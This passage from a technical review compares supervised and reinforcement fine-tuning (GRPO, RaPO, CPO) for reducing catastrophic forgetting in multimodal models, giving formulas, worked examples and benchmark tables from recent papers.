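| $\hat g$ only | 64.6 | 53.7 |
| $\hat g$ and replay | 65.2 (500 per task) | 73.8 (2,000 per task) |
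| Joint training | 66.3 | 74.8 |

On VQAv2, where all question types share one collection of photographs, $\hat g$ worked almost as well without replaying stored examples. On UCIT, it led with replay but did worse than every rival without it. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the large changes between UCIT's tasks. Results on a sequence of four datasets with similar photographs support this explanation, with $\hat g$ alone scoring 62.1% and replay alone scoring 57.8%. It is unclear whether the rival methods also used stored examples, so replay may explain part of the lead on UCIT.

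### Why a model's own answers move it less

All the methods so far use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The most common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), turns each reward $R_i$ into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

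$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If two of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no training signal.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that this form of training forgets less because it keeps the model closer to its starting distribution. They measure the distance on the new task's questions, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model $\pi_0$ to the trained model $\pi$:

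$$D=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose a picture shows a bus, and both "bus" and "coach" count as correct, but the original model prefers "truck". Suppose also that both kinds of training raise accuracy to 90%, but the supervised labels are always "coach".

| Probability of each answer | Truck | Bus | Coach | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
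| Original model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| After reinforcement | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| After supervised training on "coach" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.42 |

Reinforcement can only strengthen answers that the model already produces, so "bus" stays four times as likely as "coach". Supervised training moves the model towards whichever word the labels contain. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement converges to the closest of the fully correct solutions. Their proof uses the divergence with the two distributions swapped, so it supports the measured pattern but does not fully derive it.

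They tested the idea on a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters and on a robot-control model. At equal accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. Models trained by reinforcement learning only on correct answers did about as well as those trained with GRPO, so the protection does not come from penalising wrong answers. In a small experiment with digits, a model trained by supervised learning on labels chosen to minimise the divergence forgot even less than models trained by reinforcement learning. The benefit therefore seems to come from the answers used for training rather than from the reinforcement learning algorithm.

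The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, a correlation of 0.52 across its models and datasets, and noted that a larger divergence does not always mean more forgetting.

### Supervised and reinforcement training on multimodal models

*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which learned seven question-answering tasks in turn, without replay. ReMax and RLOO are reinforcement methods that differ from GRPO mainly in how they calculate the advantage. Forgetting is the average change from each task's best score. PathVQA is the set of medical questions, and MMMU and MMLU-Pro test general knowledge.

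| Accuracy (%) | Seven tasks, final | Forgetting | PathVQA | MMMU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.5 | – | 21.8 | 52.1 | 47.5 |
| Supervised, in sequence | 54.0 | −10.4 | 62.2 | 40.1 | 30.6 |
| ReMax | 53.9 | −3.8 | 33.3 | 48.7 | 35.4 |
| RLOO | 59.6 | −2.1 | 40.5 | 53.7 | 45.1 |
| GRPO | 60.0 | −2.3 | 41.3 | 54.2 | 48.3 |
| Supervised, all tasks together | 62.9 | – | 61.6 | 47.8 | 33.2 |

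GRPO caused much less forgetting than supervised training and slightly improved general knowledge. Supervised training harmed general knowledge even when the model learned all seven tasks together, so learning them in sequence was not the only cause. ReMax also caused little forgetting, but the model learned so little that its final performance was no better than with supervised training.

GRPO usually includes a penalty on divergence from a reference model. Removing it lowered the final score only from 60.0% to 59.5%, although training became unstable. This is compatible with the argument in *RL's Razor*, whose experiments used no such penalty. Removing the written reasoning before each answer also made little difference. Lai and colleagues instead credit the zero advantages that GRPO assigns when the model always gets a question right or always gets it wrong. GRPO does not update the model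 on these questions, while supervised training keeps pushing it towards the given answer.

*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) taught Qwen2.5-VL models to solve jigsaw puzzles, a task chosen because it was missing from existing pre-training data. The models learned quickly with supervised fine-tuning but suffered severe forgetting, while with reinforcement fine-tuning they learned more slowly and retained more prior knowledge. The paper attributes the difference mainly to the answers used for training.

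### RaPO: rewarding answers close to the previous model's

In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested GRPO on harder sequences, in which new classes keep arriving. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B on 200 ImageNet-R classes in ten steps, with five labelled images per class. GRPO reached a final accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 64.5% for supervised training, but the GRPO-trained model still lost 20 points to forgetting. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reported in *NeurIPS 2026* that the conference had accepted the paper.

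Lou and colleagues found that answers with the same reward could differ greatly in how far they departed from the previous task's model. In a test on groups of entirely correct answers, rewarding only those with low drift reduced forgetting, and rewarding only those with high drift increased it. Their method, RaPO (Retention-aware Policy Optimization), therefore measures the drift of each sampled answer $y$ of $m$ tokens:

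$$\bar D(y)=\max\left(0,\;\frac1m\sum_{s=1}^{m}\ln\frac{\pi_t(y_s\mid x,y_{<s})}{\pi_{t-1}(y_s\mid x,y_{<s})}\right)$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the current model and $\pi_{t-1}$ a frozen copy from the end of the previous task. The total reward is

$$R=R_{\text{task}}+0.5\,e^{-20\bar D(y)}$$

Two correct answers with a task reward of 2 and drifts of 0.01 and 0.10 receive totals of 2.41 and 2.07. GRPO would reward them equally, but RaPO makes the first more likely. RaPO also stabilises the advantages by dividing by a slowly updated average that carries over from one task to the next, instead of by each group's own standard deviation.

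The table gives final accuracy and forgetting for ten-step sequences on three image collections and for five-step object detection, which is scored by average precision.

| Final score / forgetting | ImageNet-R | Bird species | ImageNet-A | COCO detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 64.5 / 39.8 | 19.1 / 71.3 | 28.2 / 66.9 | 7.1 / 13.4 |
| Supervised with LwF | 69.8 / 26.8 | 23.1 / 54.5 | 23.0 / 68.5 | 13.9 / 7.3 |
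| GRPO | 74.7 / 20.0 | 28.7 / 45.5 | 37.4 / 28.9 | 14.6 / 6.7 |
| RaPO | 85.9 / 4.7 | 45.2 / 19.1 | 44.6 / 20.2 | 19.3 / 1.4 |
| GRPO, all data together | 91.5 | 52.2 | 69.8 | 23.5 |

RaPO removed most of GRPO's forgetting on ImageNet-R and in object detection. On ImageNet-A with ten steps, it still lost 20 points to forgetting and ended 25 points below joint training; with 20 steps, it lost 35 points to forgetting. Both parts of RaPO contribute, since on ImageNet-R the drift reward alone cut forgetting to 8.4 points and the stabilised advantages alone cut it to 13.2.

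Lou and colleagues chose a small, older model because newer ones might already recognise the classes. Their prompts list every class learned so far, so the model does not need to retain the names. *Taming the Implicit* (2026) uses almost the same abbreviation, RAPO, for a different method, which adjusts each training example's influence according to its estimated risk. On MLLM-CL, RAPO reduced RLOO's forgetting by 79.8%.

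### More forgetting on newer tasks

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) objected that the datasets used by Lai and colleagues were two to seven years older than the model, which may already have been trained on similar material. The original model already scored 90.5% on ScienceQA, for instance. Luo and colleagues assembled five datasets from 2025, covering medical books, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts, and trained Qwen3-VL-4B on them one after another.

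| Accuracy (%) | Just after each task | End of sequence | Eleven general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 34.5 | 59.5 |
| Supervised | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GRPO with divergence penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | – |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

GRPO lost 10.9 points between learning and the end, about half as much as supervised training, and it also damaged general abilities. The usual divergence penalty helped somewhat in this model but not consistently across model sizes. Luo and colleagues argue that it looks at the wrong data, because it compares the models on questions from the current task, whereas forgetting depends on how the answers to old questions change. They prove that the average reward on an old task cannot change by more than

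$$B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\text{old}}}$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ the maximum answer length and $\bar D_{\text{old}}$ the average divergence per token on the old task. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 100 tokens, a divergence of 0.0002 limits the loss to 10 points. A divergence of 0.02 gives a limit of 100 points, which is no protection.

Their method, CPO (Continual Policy Optimization), has no old questions to measure this on, so it protects the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, much as RegLoRA does in SEFE. The choice of weights matters, since protecting a random set of the same size gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%. CPO lost just 2.4 points over the sequence, and its average on general benchmarks rose, although one of them, RealWorldQA, fell from 68.2% to 49.4%.

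### Slower learning and checkable rewards

Models trained with reinforcement learning may forget less partly because they learn less from the new training. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, GRPO raised PathVQA scores by 19.5 points, while supervised training raised them by 40.4. They also used a learning rate ten times higher for supervised training, which could increase both learning and forgetting.

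Slower learning can explain part of reinforcement learning's advantage in forgetting on some tasks, but not all of it. Over all seven tasks, GRPO learned about two points less than supervised training but forgot eight points less. Adding the forgetting back to the final scores gives an average best accuracy of 64.4% for supervised training and 62.3% for GRPO. In the study by Luo and colleagues, GSPO learned more than supervised training and still forgot less, by 14.2 points against 22.5.

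The need for checkable rewards is a more serious limit. All these experiments used answers that a program can grade, such as a class name, a number or a bounding box. A caption or an explanation has many acceptable versions, and a poor scoring rule could teach the model the wrong thing. Even with gradable answers, the model must sometimes succeed by chance. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, all eight attempts fail on about two thirds of questions. Luo and colleagues dealt with this in navigation tasks by giving partial credit for each correct step, which works only when an answer can be divided into steps.

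Training only selected layers needs no reward and also works for open-ended answers. It is not yet clear whether this or reinforcement learning gives the better balance where both are possible. Zhu and colleagues and Lai and colleagues both trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and included PathVQA and TextVQA, but neither study compared the two approaches.
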